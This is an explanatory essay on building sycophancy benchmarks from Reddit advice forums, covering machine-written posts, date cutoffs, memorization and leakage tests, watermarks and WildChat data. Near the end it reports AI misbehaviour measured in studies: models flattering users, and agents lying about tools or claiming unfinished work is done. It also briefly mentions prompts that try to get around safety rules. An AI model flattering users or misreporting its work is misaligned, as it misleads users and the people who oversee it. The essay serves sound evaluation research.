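In the first version of ELEPHANT, six of the eight models averaged between 83% and 84% across the four behaviours on the open-ended questions. Suppose machines had written 10% of the questions. If one model scored 10 points higher on those than on human questions and another scored the same on both, the gap between them would change by one point, which could reorder these six. But their order was already unreliable, because differences this small could arise by chance. Gemini averaged 61%, so it would have remained the least sycophantic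 whatever the models did on a tenth of the questions.

### False trends in refreshed sets

Some builders may replace their items every year so that models can't have trained on them. If the share of machine-written items rises from one edition to the next, scores can change even though the models haven't.

We assume that a model clears the poster in 42% of human-written YTA posts and 22% of machine-written ones. We also assume the shares below, which are loosely based on the estimates for Reddit posts.

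| Edition | Machine share | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 41.8% |
| 2024 | 3% | 41.4% |
| 2025 | 10% | 40.0% |
| 2026 | 15% | 39.0% |

The model seems to have become 2.8 points less sycophantic in three years. With 2,000 posts per edition, the margin of error for comparing two editions is 3.0 points, so a careful reader might dismiss the change as chance. With 5,000 posts the margin is 1.9 points, and the improvement would look real. If models were instead more lenient on machine-written posts, they would seem to be getting more sycophantic.

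The human baseline would drift more slowly, because machines write a smaller share of replies. If that share rose from 0.5% to 2%, the validation baseline would rise from 22.3% to 23.1%. The drift could be much faster if many commenters started using chatbots to make their replies more polite.

An evaluator can detect a false trend by running one open model with fixed weights on every edition, using the same settings and judge. If its score falls by three points, the items have changed, and a similar fall in other models' scores is weak evidence of progress. The cause may be machine text, but it may also be a change in the topics or the forum's rules. Subtracting the three points from every model's score isn't safe, because the new items may affect other models' scores differently.

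### Checks an evaluator can run

The simplest check is to report results separately for items from before and after ChatGPT's release. It works best on human answers, because it doesn't matter whether models saw the older ones in training. If half of ELEPHANT's 3,027 human answers to open-ended questions came from each period, the margin of error for the difference in validation rates would be about 3 percentage points. Assuming machine-written answers validate 54 points more often than human ones, the check could detect a machine share of about 5.5% or more in the newer half. A smaller share could go unnoticed, and a difference might also mean that people had changed how they give advice.

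For prompts, the evaluator can also compare posts with high and low detector scores. Suppose machines wrote 300 of 2,000 new posts, and a detector catches 240 of these and wrongly flags two human posts. The margin of error for the difference between flagged and unflagged posts would be about 6.6 points. Because machines wrote only 15% of the posts, the uncertainty about the overall error would be only about 1 point.

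Flagged posts may differ from the others in style as well as authorship. To check for this, the evaluator can make the same comparison on pre-ChatGPT posts from the same forum, lowering the threshold so that enough posts are flagged. If model behavior also differs on old posts with high detector scores, style explains at least part of the original difference.

Finally, the evaluator can report bounds that don't depend on knowing which items are machine-written. If machines wrote a share s of the items and the measured rate is p, the human-item rate must be between

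(p − s) / (1 − s) and p / (1 − s)

The lower bound applies if every machine-written item showed the behaviour, and the upper bound if none did. If p is smaller than s, the lower bound is zero. The bounds don't account for sampling error.

| Measured rate | 2% machine-written | 5% machine-written | 15% machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (people validating the user) | 20.4% to 22.4% | 17.9% to 23.2% | 8.2% to 25.9% |
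| 42% (models clearing an at-fault poster) | 40.8% to 42.9% | 38.9% to 44.2% | 31.8% to 49.4% |

Even if machines had written 15% of the human answers, people would have validated the user at most 25.9% of the time, and models would still lead by 50 points. That finding holds without a detector. In the second row, however, a 15% machine share would mean an evaluator couldn't tell whether a model that scored 42% was really more or less lenient on human posts than one that scored 45%.

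These bounds allow for extreme behaviour on the machine-written items, so they are often wider than necessary. If a paired experiment showed that models' rates differed by at most 20 points between human-written and machine-written posts, the range for the 42% model would narrow to 39–45%. The evaluator should state the assumed share and difference beside the result, so that readers can recalculate the range when better estimates appear.

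## Does keeping only text from before ChatGPT solve the problem?

A cutoff date mostly solves the authorship problem. People wrote nearly everything posted on Reddit before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so the cutoff keeps out machine-written posts more reliably than a detector does, and it doesn't exclude people for writing like a chatbot. But the remaining posts are old. Developers have probably trained current models on many of them, and the people who wrote them were addressing strangers on a forum at a time when hardly anyone asked a chatbot for advice.

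### Old steel and old words

Supporters of a cutoff often compare old text to steel made before 1945. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, so later steel picked up traces of radioactive particles from nuclear weapons tests. Very sensitive radiation detectors needed cleaner metal, and old ships were a good source. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025) gives the example of a shielded room in Richland, Washington, which contains steel from the hull of the battleship USS Indiana. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald applied the comparison to data. In March 2023 John Graham-Cumming, who later joined the board of the internet company Cloudflare, set up a website about sources of text from before widespread AI generation.

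The comparison is less apt because a physicist can measure how radioactive a piece of steel is, but a researcher usually has to infer who wrote a post, and its date is only a clue. Pant points out that the Associated Press was already publishing automated reports on company earnings in 2015, and that many people still write without AI.

The best-known project to stop at a cutoff is wordfreq, which records how often people use words in many languages. Its data end in 2021. In 2024, developer Robyn Speer (rspeer) wrote in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." One of her examples was "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that the word became about ten times as common overall. She also gave reasons unrelated to contamination, including the price of data and her dislike of the AI industry.

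### Where researchers get old posts

Pushshift, a project that began copying Reddit in 2015, supplied the data for much of the research on the site. It saved posts and comments soon after people wrote them and let anyone download the copies. In 2023 Reddit cut off its supply of new data, then restored access only for moderators. A volunteer project called Arctic Shift has continued the archive, and files from both projects are available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data.

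Reddit also has an official access programme for researchers, which *DailyDilemmas* (2024) used to collect r/AmITheAsshole posts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) took post IDs from Academic Torrents, then downloaded the posts and comments from Reddit.

Being able to download a file doesn't give a researcher the right to republish it. Reddit users keep the rights to what they write, no open licence covers their posts, and Reddit's terms limit how researchers can use data from the site. An archive may also contain posts that users have since deleted, perhaps because they regretted sharing personal details.

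Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has clearer terms. Its users publish under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit, provided that adapted versions carry the same licence. Since 2024 the company has offered its data files through its own website and asked people who download them to agree not to train language models on them. Most of the sites cover technical subjects, but one, Interpersonal Skills, has questions about relatives and coworkers. Reddit and Stack Exchange have both changed their terms in recent years, so builders should keep a copy of the terms in force on the day they download the data.

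The simplest option is a collection that another researcher has already published, which also keeps the text as it was on the day someone saved it. Besides O'Brien's, there is Scruples, with 32,000 r/AmITheAsshole dilemmas and 625,000 judgments. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) released 102,998 posts from 2013 to April 2020, with over 7 million comments that contain a verdict. Researchers still use that dataset. For example, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) drew its 135 dilemmas from it.

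### How early should the cutoff be?

Researchers have chosen quite different cutoff dates. *GPT-generated Text Detection* (Qazi, Shiao and Papalexakis, 2024) accepted only Reddit posts from before November 2022, to keep ChatGPT's writing out of its human examples. The paper gives ChatGPT's release date as 31 October, a month too early, which only made the cutoff slightly stricter.

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, used text from before 2021 for SHIELD, a test of detectors of machine-written text that includes 87,500 human documents. They say this date guarantees human authorship because it predates language models. But OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and let outside developers use GPT-3 in 2020, so the date doesn't guarantee it. One of SHIELD's seven sources is also "pink slime", partisan websites that imitate local newspapers and are known for automated stories,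 so some of those "human" documents may have come from templates.

In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared Reddit with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They used only Reddit posts from before 2018 to minimise AI-generated content. They collected the machine text in early 2026, so the human text was at least eight years older. Differences between the two could therefore partly reflect changes in what people discuss online.

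Other researchers worry more about training leakage and choose the newest posts they can get. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used r/AmITheAsshole posts from January to March 2025 to reduce overlap with training data. The debate study used the same three months for a similar reason.

| Study | Posts used | Reason for the dates | Main remaining concern |
|---|---|---|---|
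| Hadad and colleagues | Before 2018 | To minimise AI text | Age |
| Ayoobi and colleagues | Before 2021 | To guarantee human authorship | Early language models and automated news |
| Qazi and colleagues | Before November 2022 | To exclude ChatGPT | No date among the listed criteria for comments |
| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | January to March 2025 | To reduce training leakage | Machine-written posts |
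| *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* | January to March 2025 | To reduce training leakage | Machine-written posts |

For most forum-based tests, a cutoff in late 2022 seems early enough. Pangram flagged none of the roughly 300 pre-ChatGPT posts in the r/ADHD sample, which suggests it would flag fewer than 1% of such posts. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 1.3% of Reddit comments from 2022, and most of those were probably false positives. Moving the cutoff back to 2018 could therefore remove only a little machine text, and it would discard most of r/AmITheAsshole, which only became widely popular around 2019.

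### What the date doesn't guarantee

Even an early cutoff lets some machine text through. Reddit had simple bots long before chatbots, and people could already post the output of Google Translate. A bot that repeats one sentence is easy to remove because its comments are nearly identical. Machine translation is harder to spot, but the source text was at least written by a person.

A date cutoff also doesn't remove invented stories. This matters less for a sycophancy test, because people still made up the quarrel and judged it. It matters more if the researcher wants to know how models treat real problems.

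Later edits are the easiest to overlook, because an edited Reddit comment keeps its original posting date. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) removed posts that contained a note beginning "EDIT:", because their structure was more complicated. This also removes some later edits, but only those the poster mentioned. Reddit's own data mark edited posts and comments, which is a better basis for a filter. But most edits have nothing to do with AI, and excluding all edited text would remove many contributions from people who came back to answer questions.

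#### The dates in ELEPHANT

ELEPHANT's r/AmITheAsshole posts illustrate the problem because their parts have different dates. In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues name two earlier collections as sources, but their appendix traces all 4,000 posts to O'Brien's. If they used the text in her file, that text predates ChatGPT.

The researchers downloaded the top comments only later, for a paper that appeared in May 2025. By then, commenters could have edited or deleted their comments. If a top comment was deleted, a lower-ranked one would have taken its place, possibly with a different verdict. Late votes are less of a concern, because for years Reddit closed threads to new votes and comments after six months.

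Few people have reason to run a five-year-old comment through a chatbot, so this part of the human baseline is probably almost entirely human-written. Even if 1% of the comments were ordinary chatbot answers, the 7% validation rate would be only about half a percentage point too high.

A builder can compare the verdict code in the downloaded comment with O'Brien's file, which stores each post's verdict as it stood in 2020. A mismatch would suggest that the top comment had changed. To check the wording, the builder can look up the same comment in an old Pushshift file. A copy saved minutes after posting has the original words but hardly any votes, so it can't confirm that the comment became the top one.

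Of the 3,027 open-ended questions with human answers, 1,847 come from r/LifeProTips, 983 from r/relationships, 158 from r/advice and 39 from advice columns. Before treating this baseline as pre-ChatGPT, a builder would have to find the dates of the 2,988 answers from Reddit. The publication dates of the source studies aren't enough, since a paper from 2025 may contain answers from 2019.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

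Training leakage is worse when the answer leaks along with the question. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked six multiple-choice tests for leaked questions, with and without their answers. They searched the web for each question with its correct answer, then checked whether the pages they found were in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that developers often train on. The share of leaked items ranged from 1.1% for Winogrande, whose questions people wrote from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. Most of the leaked questions appeared with their answers.

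A thread on r/AmITheAsshole has the same weakness, because the post and the commenters' verdicts are on one page.

Li, Guo and colleagues found that leakage raised accuracy by up to 14% on C-Eval and 7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only slightly on MMLU. Larger models tended to benefit more. These figures compare leaked questions with questions that hadn't leaked, so if the questions people copy around the web are easier, part of the difference isn't due to memorization.

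#### How to test for memory

The most direct test is to give a model the beginning of a text and see whether it can continue it word for word. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each riddle. All nine completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth", but no model completed some less familiar ones. Models that recited more riddles also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. With only nine models, though, the stronger ones may simply have been better at both reciting and reasoning.

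*ANIMASK* (2026) used five tests to check whether a model had memorized the stories in its evaluation set. The model had to identify a story from its first 300 words, fill in a hidden character name, continue a passage exactly, predict the ending from a summary of the beginning, and describe the story from its title. Some results suggested memorization, but the researchers checked all of these by hand and found no evidence of it. For example, some of the hidden names were easy to guess.

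A model could also guess a Reddit verdict without remembering the thread, such as "NTA" for a woman whose mother-in-law wore white to her wedding. Researchers therefore need a control group of texts that the model can't have seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) used 3,000 Wikipedia entries from one model's training data and 3,000 from after its training data ended. If a model does equally well on both groups, its success isn't evidence that it remembers the texts.

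The best evidence on whether models have memorised Reddit comments is reassuring, but it dates from 2023. For *Beyond Memorization*, researchers cut long Reddit comments in two and asked models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to supply the next 50 tokens. They read every continuation that was fairly similar to the original and found two well-known jokes, 13 web addresses and three other items, including a paragraph of law and an online meme. They found no sign that the models had memorised the personal comments.

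Models could memorise popular r/AmITheAsshole posts more easily than ordinary comments, because news sites, podcasts and video channels repeat them. Evaluation sets that require a minimum score favour these posts. A model could also have learned the verdict without being able to reproduce the story.

#### Do models remember r/AmITheAsshole verdicts?

There seems to be no published test of this. The results of the first ELEPHANT paper do at least set a limit for the models of early 2025. On the 4,000 posts, half of them YTA and half NTA, GPT-4o gave the crowd's verdict 72% of the time when it could answer only with a code. Suppose it remembered the verdict on a share m of the posts, always repeated it, and guessed on the rest. Then

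m + 0.5 × (1 − m) = 0.72

and m is 44%. Since GPT-4o could surely do better than guess on posts it didn't remember, the true share must be lower. It could be zero. The calculation would fail only if GPT-4o often remembered the verdict and gave a different answer anyway.

Leakage would also make models look less sycophantic in ELEPHANT's main result than they are, because a model that has memorized the crowd's verdict against a poster is less likely to clear that poster. If a model had memorized and repeated 10% of the YTA verdicts, and it cleared 42% of posters overall, it would have cleared 46.7% of the remaining posters. Leakage can't explain why models cleared so many people, but it could make one model look better than another that had trained on less Reddit text.

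Researchers could fairly easily test whether a model has memorized the verdicts on old posts. They could give it only the titles of 1,000 old posts and 1,000 posts from after its training data ended, with equal numbers of YTA and NTA verdicts in each group, and ask it to guess the verdicts. If it got 70% right for the old posts and 62% for the new ones, the 8-point difference would be well outside the margin of error of about 4 points. Researchers should also check that people find the verdicts equally easy to guess from both sets of titles, since the forum may have changed.

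#### Remedies that bring machine text back

Some researchers rewrite old posts to try to stop a model from recognising them from its training. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to retell r/AmITheAsshole dilemmas without the forum's usual language and structure. It then used the same model to check three times whether each new version seemed to come from the forum. It kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never recognised, which left 1,618 dilemmas.

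This probably makes word-for-word recall less useful, but it also means that a model has written every prompt. The remaining dilemmas may also be unusual, since they are the few that didn't resemble r/AmITheAsshole even to a suspicious reader. A model that recognises the forum doesn't necessarily remember the verdict, because it can tell where a post about a wedding guest list comes from without having seen that post.

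Fresh posts avoid the rewriting but include machine text from the forum. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* kept 2,939 posts from early 2025, all at least 1,000 characters long. If r/AmITheAsshole resembled the other communities for which estimates exist, machines wrote or heavily edited perhaps 300 to 600 of them. Fresh posts also protect against leakage only temporarily. These were new to the models of 2025, but models released in late 2026 may well have trained on them, so anyone who reuses the set now could have both machine text and leakage.

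### What an old set misses

A set that ends in 2020 has no posts from people asking whether it was wrong to let ChatGPT write their wedding vows. It has little about the pandemic and nothing about the years since. People's judgments may also have changed, for instance on whether an employee can refuse to come into the office. Pant notes that writers who made the steel comparison in 2023 already warned that old data alone wouldn't be enough, because language and the world keep changing.

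It's hard to measure how quickly a pre-ChatGPT set becomes outdated, because newer forum text includes machine writing. If a word becomes more common on Reddit after 2022, the increase may come from people or from chatbots. The drop in Ibrahim and Zaki's detector scores suggests that forum writing has changed for other reasons too, but it doesn't show whether models would respond differently to the newer writing.

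Posts from before ChatGPT are more useful for measuring how a forum changes without machine-written text. An evaluator could run the same models on posts from each year from 2018 to 2021. If the share of at-fault posters whom the models judged not at fault barely moved over those years, a 2021 set is probably still usable. If it moved by two points a year, a 2020 set would be a poor guide to 2026, even if people wrote every post in it.

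Changes in norms need a separate check, because people's judgments of the same post can change. Researchers could ask people today to judge old posts without seeing the original verdicts. The participants recruited by Isley and colleagues sometimes disagreed with Reddit's old verdicts, but paid participants differ from Reddit voters in other ways, so the verdicts' age may not be the reason. Researchers could also ask similar participants to judge recent posts. If they disagreed with Reddit equally often on old and recent posts, changing norms would be an unlikely explanation.

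Forum posts are also written for a different audience than chatbot queries. Someone who posts on r/AmITheAsshole expects thousands of strangers to pass judgment, and tells the story accordingly. Someone who asks a chatbot may write two lines and explain more if it asks. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* has a model turn posts into short chatbot queries, but this again replaces human wording with a machine's. Newer forum posts wouldn't help, because their authors are still writing to a forum.

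How much the age of the prompts matters depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether models flatter people more than other people do, an old quarrel about a borrowed car is probably as good as a new one. Age matters more for a test meant to estimate how often today's users get bad advice. Even then, somewhat old prompts can be informative. Sheahan and Carroll ranked recent models using chats from 2023 and 2024, and their ranking closely matched the one from a modern synthetic audit.

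### Running an old set beside a new one

A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed set from before ChatGPT and run it alongside a new set with a known collection date. The old set gives a reliable human baseline, while the new one covers current topics and contains posts that the latest models haven't trained on. Both should come from the same forum and follow the same rules for length, score and verdict. Otherwise, differences in filtering would also affect the comparison.

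If a model gets nearly the same score on the old posts and the new ones, neither leakage nor machine-written stories are likely to be a large problem. The two errors could still cancel each other. For example, leakage might lower a model's measured sycophancy by three points on the old posts while machine-written stories lower it by three points on the new ones.

A difference between the sets is harder to interpret. It could come from leakage in the old posts, machine text in the new ones, or changes in the forum and its users. Testing one model on two sets isn't enough to tell which.

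Adding a second model can help isolate leakage. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation* used GPT models' training-data cutoff dates to study programming and maths problems released over many years. Pass rates varied with a problem's release date and its popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the researchers took as strong evidence of contamination.

The same approach could work for forum verdicts. Suppose an older model's training data end in 2023 and a newer model's in 2025. The invented figures below show the share of posts on which each model agrees with the crowd.

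| Year of the posts | Older model | Newer model | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70%, possibly seen | 76%, possibly seen | 6 points |
| 2024 | 64%, unseen | 74%, possibly seen | 10 points |
| 2026 | 63%, unseen | 68%, unseen | 5 points |

The newer model leads by 5 points on the 2026 posts, which neither model has seen, so 5 points is a fair estimate of how much better it is at predicting verdicts. It leads by 10 points on the 2024 posts, which only the newer model could have seen, so leakage may account for about 5 points of that lead. Machine text and changing topics are less likely explanations, because both models judged the same posts. They could still be responsible if they affected one model more than the other, for example if the newer model were especially good at predicting verdicts on stories written by chatbots.

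An evaluator would need many posts for this. If the two models disagree on a quarter of the posts, 1,000 posts from each year give a margin of error of about 4.4 points for the change in the lead, so a 5-point effect would be barely detectable. With 4,000 posts per year, the margin falls to 2.2 points.

The design is less good at separating machine text from real changes in what people write, because both appear in the newer posts. A sudden change after 2022, following several steady years, would suggest machine text, but Reddit's 2023 protests and new moderation rules came at about the same time and could also explain it. The evaluator could then compare new posts that have high detector scores with those that have low ones. If the low-scoring posts still differ from the old ones, machine text that the detector can recognise isn't the main reason, and the forum has probably changed in other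 ways.

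## Can records of origin or new collection guarantee human authorship?

No record attached to a forum post can guarantee that a person wrote it. Account histories, edit logs and archive copies can show which account posted a text and when, but a chatbot may still have written it. Researchers can get stronger evidence for new writing by watching people produce it, but people who are paid and watched may not write as they would at home.

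### What a Reddit record shows

An account's age doesn't guarantee that a person writes its posts, although an account that has posted about gardening since 2015 seems more likely to belong to a person than one that appeared last week. People sell old accounts, and age adds little to the price. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists prices from 2 November 2026, when one seller charged about 9 cents for a new Reddit account and 56 cents for one registered in 2022. Another seller charged 20 cents to post a customer's comment from an "aged" account.

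An account's old posts are better evidence than its age. Posts from before ChatGPT's release show how the person writes unaided, so a builder can run a detector on them and compare their scores with the new post's. If the old posts also score high, the person probably writes that way. If only the new post scores high, either the person has started using a chatbot or somebody else has the account. This check only works for people who posted a lot before December 2022, so a set that required it would leave out newcomers and most of today's teenagers.

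Edit records are less useful. Reddit marks a comment as edited but doesn't show readers the earlier version. Stack Exchange publishes revisions, but only those made after the text is posted. An answer pasted from a chatbot and one that a person thought through before typing can therefore both appear as a single version with no edits.

The platform can also change its own records. According to Reagle's *Reddit's degradations and delights*, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, admitted in November 2016 to secretly editing users' comments in r/The_Donald. This is a reason to prefer a dated copy saved by someone outside Reddit, although the incident was a notorious exception and there is no reason to suspect widespread tampering.

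Such a copy is nearly conclusive evidence that a person wrote a post from 2021, but for a post from 2026 it shows only that the text hasn't changed since the copy was made. Independent copies may also become harder to get. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reports that Reddit plans to stop letting anonymous visitors browse, partly to curb scraping. Builders who collect new posts should therefore save their own copy the same day, where Reddit's terms allow it. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if the text does, so that they can later show they haven't altered it.

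### Communities that remove machine text

A builder could choose a community whose moderators ban AI writing. Such rules were unusual in the summer of 2023, when Lloyd and colleagues found them in 4% of the subreddits they examined, but in 20% of the largest 1%. They also cite their earlier finding that social-support communities were less likely than others to have such rules, which makes this approach harder to use for testing how models give personal advice.

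A rule against AI also doesn't guarantee that people chose all the words. One r/AskHistorians moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that a historian could reasonably write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it. An r/changemyview moderator accepted posts that were sufficiently the poster's own words, "just sort of juiced up by ChatGPT". Those communities care whether the ideas are the poster's, but an evaluator measuring warmth or directness cares about the wording. r/WritingPrompts bans all AI use, which is closer to what the evaluator needs, but its members write fiction.

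r/AskHistorians is among the most strictly moderated communities on Reddit. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, describes the work from the inside, as a researcher who moderates it. The team removes any answer that isn't detailed and of high quality, and treats machine-written answers the same way. Its policy allows some use of AI and lets people appeal. Even so, Gilbert writes that the moderators have banned real people whom they took for bots, and that some people who were wrongly flagged have left.

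Members make the same mistake, and once accused a famous historian with a long record in the community of using AI. Gilbert says the accused are often people learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. If moderators share these suspicions, strict moderation will skew an evaluation set much as a biased detector would. Unlike with a detector, nobody can measure the error by rerunning the moderation on old posts.

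Gilbert partly credits moderators for Reddit having much less machine text than LinkedIn. That is plausible, although people also post on the two sites for different reasons. A builder can still benefit from the moderators' work by downloading each post twice, once within hours to keep the original wording and again a month later to see whether it is still there. Posts that moderators removed in between are worth keeping in a separate file, because some of the removals will be mistakes.

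### Reddit's checks on suspected bots

On 25 March 2026 Huffman announced four measures against bots. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* lists them as labels for permitted automated accounts, continued removal of spam, checks on suspicious accounts, and better tools for reporting bots. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit was already removing around 100,000 accounts a day.

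The checks apply only to accounts that show signs of automation. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Huffman said that most users would never see one. The user of a suspected account has to confirm that a person is there, for example with Face ID or a passkey (a login that the user approves on their own device). Reddit may restrict an account that fails.

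An unlocked phone is fairly good evidence that a person is present, but it doesn't show whether that person wrote the text they posted. Reddit isn't trying to find that out. Huffman called AI-assisted writing part of how people will communicate, "albeit annoying", and said the company's current focus was on having a live human behind each account.

The University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/changemyview is a good test case. 404 Media reported that Reddit said it hadn't known about the experiment while it was running. Novaknown argues that the accounts would have passed Reddit's new check because a researcher ran each one. That is probably right, at least if Reddit had checked the accounts one at a time. A check that could detect the same few people unlocking dozens of accounts might have exposed them.

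Every record discussed so far has the same gap. Someone with a ten-year-old account, a passkey and no edited comments can paste in a reply from ChatGPT, and all of those records would still be accurate. Account checks are more useful for votes, where the concern is whether a person cast them. But Reddit doesn't publish who voted, so a builder can't check the accounts behind its votes.

The builder can also send the poster a short message asking whether they used a chatbot and for what, and requesting permission to use the post. Many people won't reply, and spammers will lie. But someone who had ChatGPT fix their spelling has little reason to hide it if the question doesn't read like an accusation. Their answer is often the only evidence that a chatbot corrected the post rather than invented it.

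### Watermarks

Some chatbots leave a statistical watermark, a pattern in their choice of words that readers can't see but a program can test for. Google's SynthID-Text was the first such watermark in real-world use, according to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024).

SynthID-Text acts when the model picks its next word. According to *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026), the program combines the preceding text with a secret key to produce a random-looking number, which it uses to give every possible next word a score for each round of a tournament. It then draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, the candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, and the last one left becomes the next word.

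Take the earlier choice between "tired" (60%), "exhausted" (30%) and "knackered" (10%), and suppose the key produces these scores:

| Word | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| tired | 0 | 1 |
| exhausted | 1 | 1 |
| knackered | 1 | 0 |

A two-round tournament needs four candidates, and in this example the program draws "tired", "exhausted", "tired" and "knackered". In the first round, "exhausted" beats one "tired" and "knackered" beats the other. In the second, "exhausted" beats "knackered", so the model writes "exhausted". If two candidates tie, the program picks one at random. The scores would change after a different sentence and "tired" might win, so over a long text the model uses each word about as often as it would without the tournament.

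A program with the key tests a text by recalculating the scores of its words and averaging them. It doesn't need to run the language model, as *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) points out. If the scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability, unmarked text averages about 0.5 and marked text averages more. The test can give earlier rounds more weight because they contribute more evidence, according to *TextSeal* (2026), but *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) found that a plain average does nearly as well.

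The size of the difference depends on how much choice the model had. With one round and the three words above, the two candidates are different words 54% of the time, and the winner then has a score of 1 three times out of four. When both candidates are the same word, it has a score of 1 half the time. The expected average is

0.54 × 0.75 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.635

A test that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch about 65% of marked texts with 100 such choices, but only about 15% with 25. The real system uses more rounds and does better, but short replies are still harder to test than long posts. Where the model gives one next word a 99% probability, both candidates are almost always the same, so the tournament leaves hardly any trace.

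A clear positive result is strong evidence that the marked model chose most of the wording. It doesn't show who supplied the story, since a person's own post would also carry the mark if a marked model translated it.

Failing to detect a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because so much machine text has no watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* reports that Google had put SynthID-Text on the Gemini website and app, but that tests found no sign of it in text from Gemini 1.5 Flash obtained through the developer interface, which agreed with what Google had said. So in 2024 Google's models produced both marked and unmarked text. People can also run open models without any watermark, and the tester needs the right key for each scheme. Rewording a marked text also weakens the signal, because each word's scores depend on the words before it.

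A clean result adds little assurance that a post is human-written. As a hypothetical example, suppose machines wrote 10% of a set of posts, half of those came from services that mark their output, and the test catches 80% of marked posts. Removing every flagged post would lower the machine share only from 10% to about 6%.

### Signed content credentials

A content credential is a cryptographically signed statement that accompanies a file. In C2PA, the main industry standard, the statement can record which program or camera produced the file and when, what edits followed, and whether a generative model was involved. The signature covers a hash of the content, so a reader can tell if anyone has changed the file or the statement.

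Credentials that record origin work best for photographs and videos that stay in one file. Copying a paragraph from a document into Reddit normally leaves the credential behind. A post without a credential could therefore be human-written, or it could be chatbot text that lost its credential or never had one.

Even an intact credential proves only what the signing program recorded. A word processor could correctly certify that someone typed 300 words into it, even if that person was reading them from a chatbot on their phone.

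### Real conversations with a chatbot

Researchers can collect the messages that people send to chatbots instead of looking for better proof that people wrote forum posts. WildChat collected such messages by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models to people who agreed to share their conversations. These users asked their own questions rather than inventing problems for a researcher.

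Sheahan and Carroll tested how well these conversations predict the behaviour of newer models. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each. They used a judge model to check the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or made-up facts, and compared the rates with estimates from about 200,000 or more real ChatGPT conversations per model.

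For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predictions were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average. If the misbehaviour rate predicted from WildChat was 0.1% of replies, the real rate might be 0.03% or 0.3%. Across all the models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. This accuracy is good for prompts two or three years old, given that some kinds of misbehaviour were thousands of times more common than others.

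Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, than for the other categories. The six include lying about tools, promising to work in the background and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. A few very bad predictions probably account for much of the difference, since nearly all predictions fell within a factor of 11.

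Old prompts may not be the main cause. Williams and colleagues used recent ChatGPT conversations in a related study and traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect simulation, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Testing agents therefore requires working tools as well as real prompts.

Accuracy within a factor of three is useful for rare, serious failures, but much too coarse to distinguish a model that validates users 42% of the time from one that does so 45% of the time. None of the 19 categories is sycophancy, and the closest is probably encouraging emotional reliance on the model. Sheahan and Carroll also compared the five models' rankings on WildChat with their rankings in real use within each category. The rank correlation averaged 0.57, so WildChat would often put closely matched models in the wrong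 order.

WildChat has no human answers, so it can't supply a human baseline. Its conversations have also been public for years, and many developers have probably trained on them.

### Do people write their own prompts?

A real conversation can still contain machine-written prompts. Some WildChat users evidently ran programs that repeatedly sent nearly the same message. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how models explain their behaviour, drew most of its prompts from WildChat and therefore kept at most five from any group with the same first 100 characters. In the later and larger WildChat-4.8M, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations and used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this traffic.

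People also paste text into their prompts. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found WildChat prompts of up to 700,000 characters. The longer ones were mostly coding requests, writing tasks with large pasted blocks, and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an experiment on industrial tasks, 29 of 64 chatbot users pasted in at least part of the task description. Pasted text isn't necessarily machine-written. It could be a letter from a landlord, for example.

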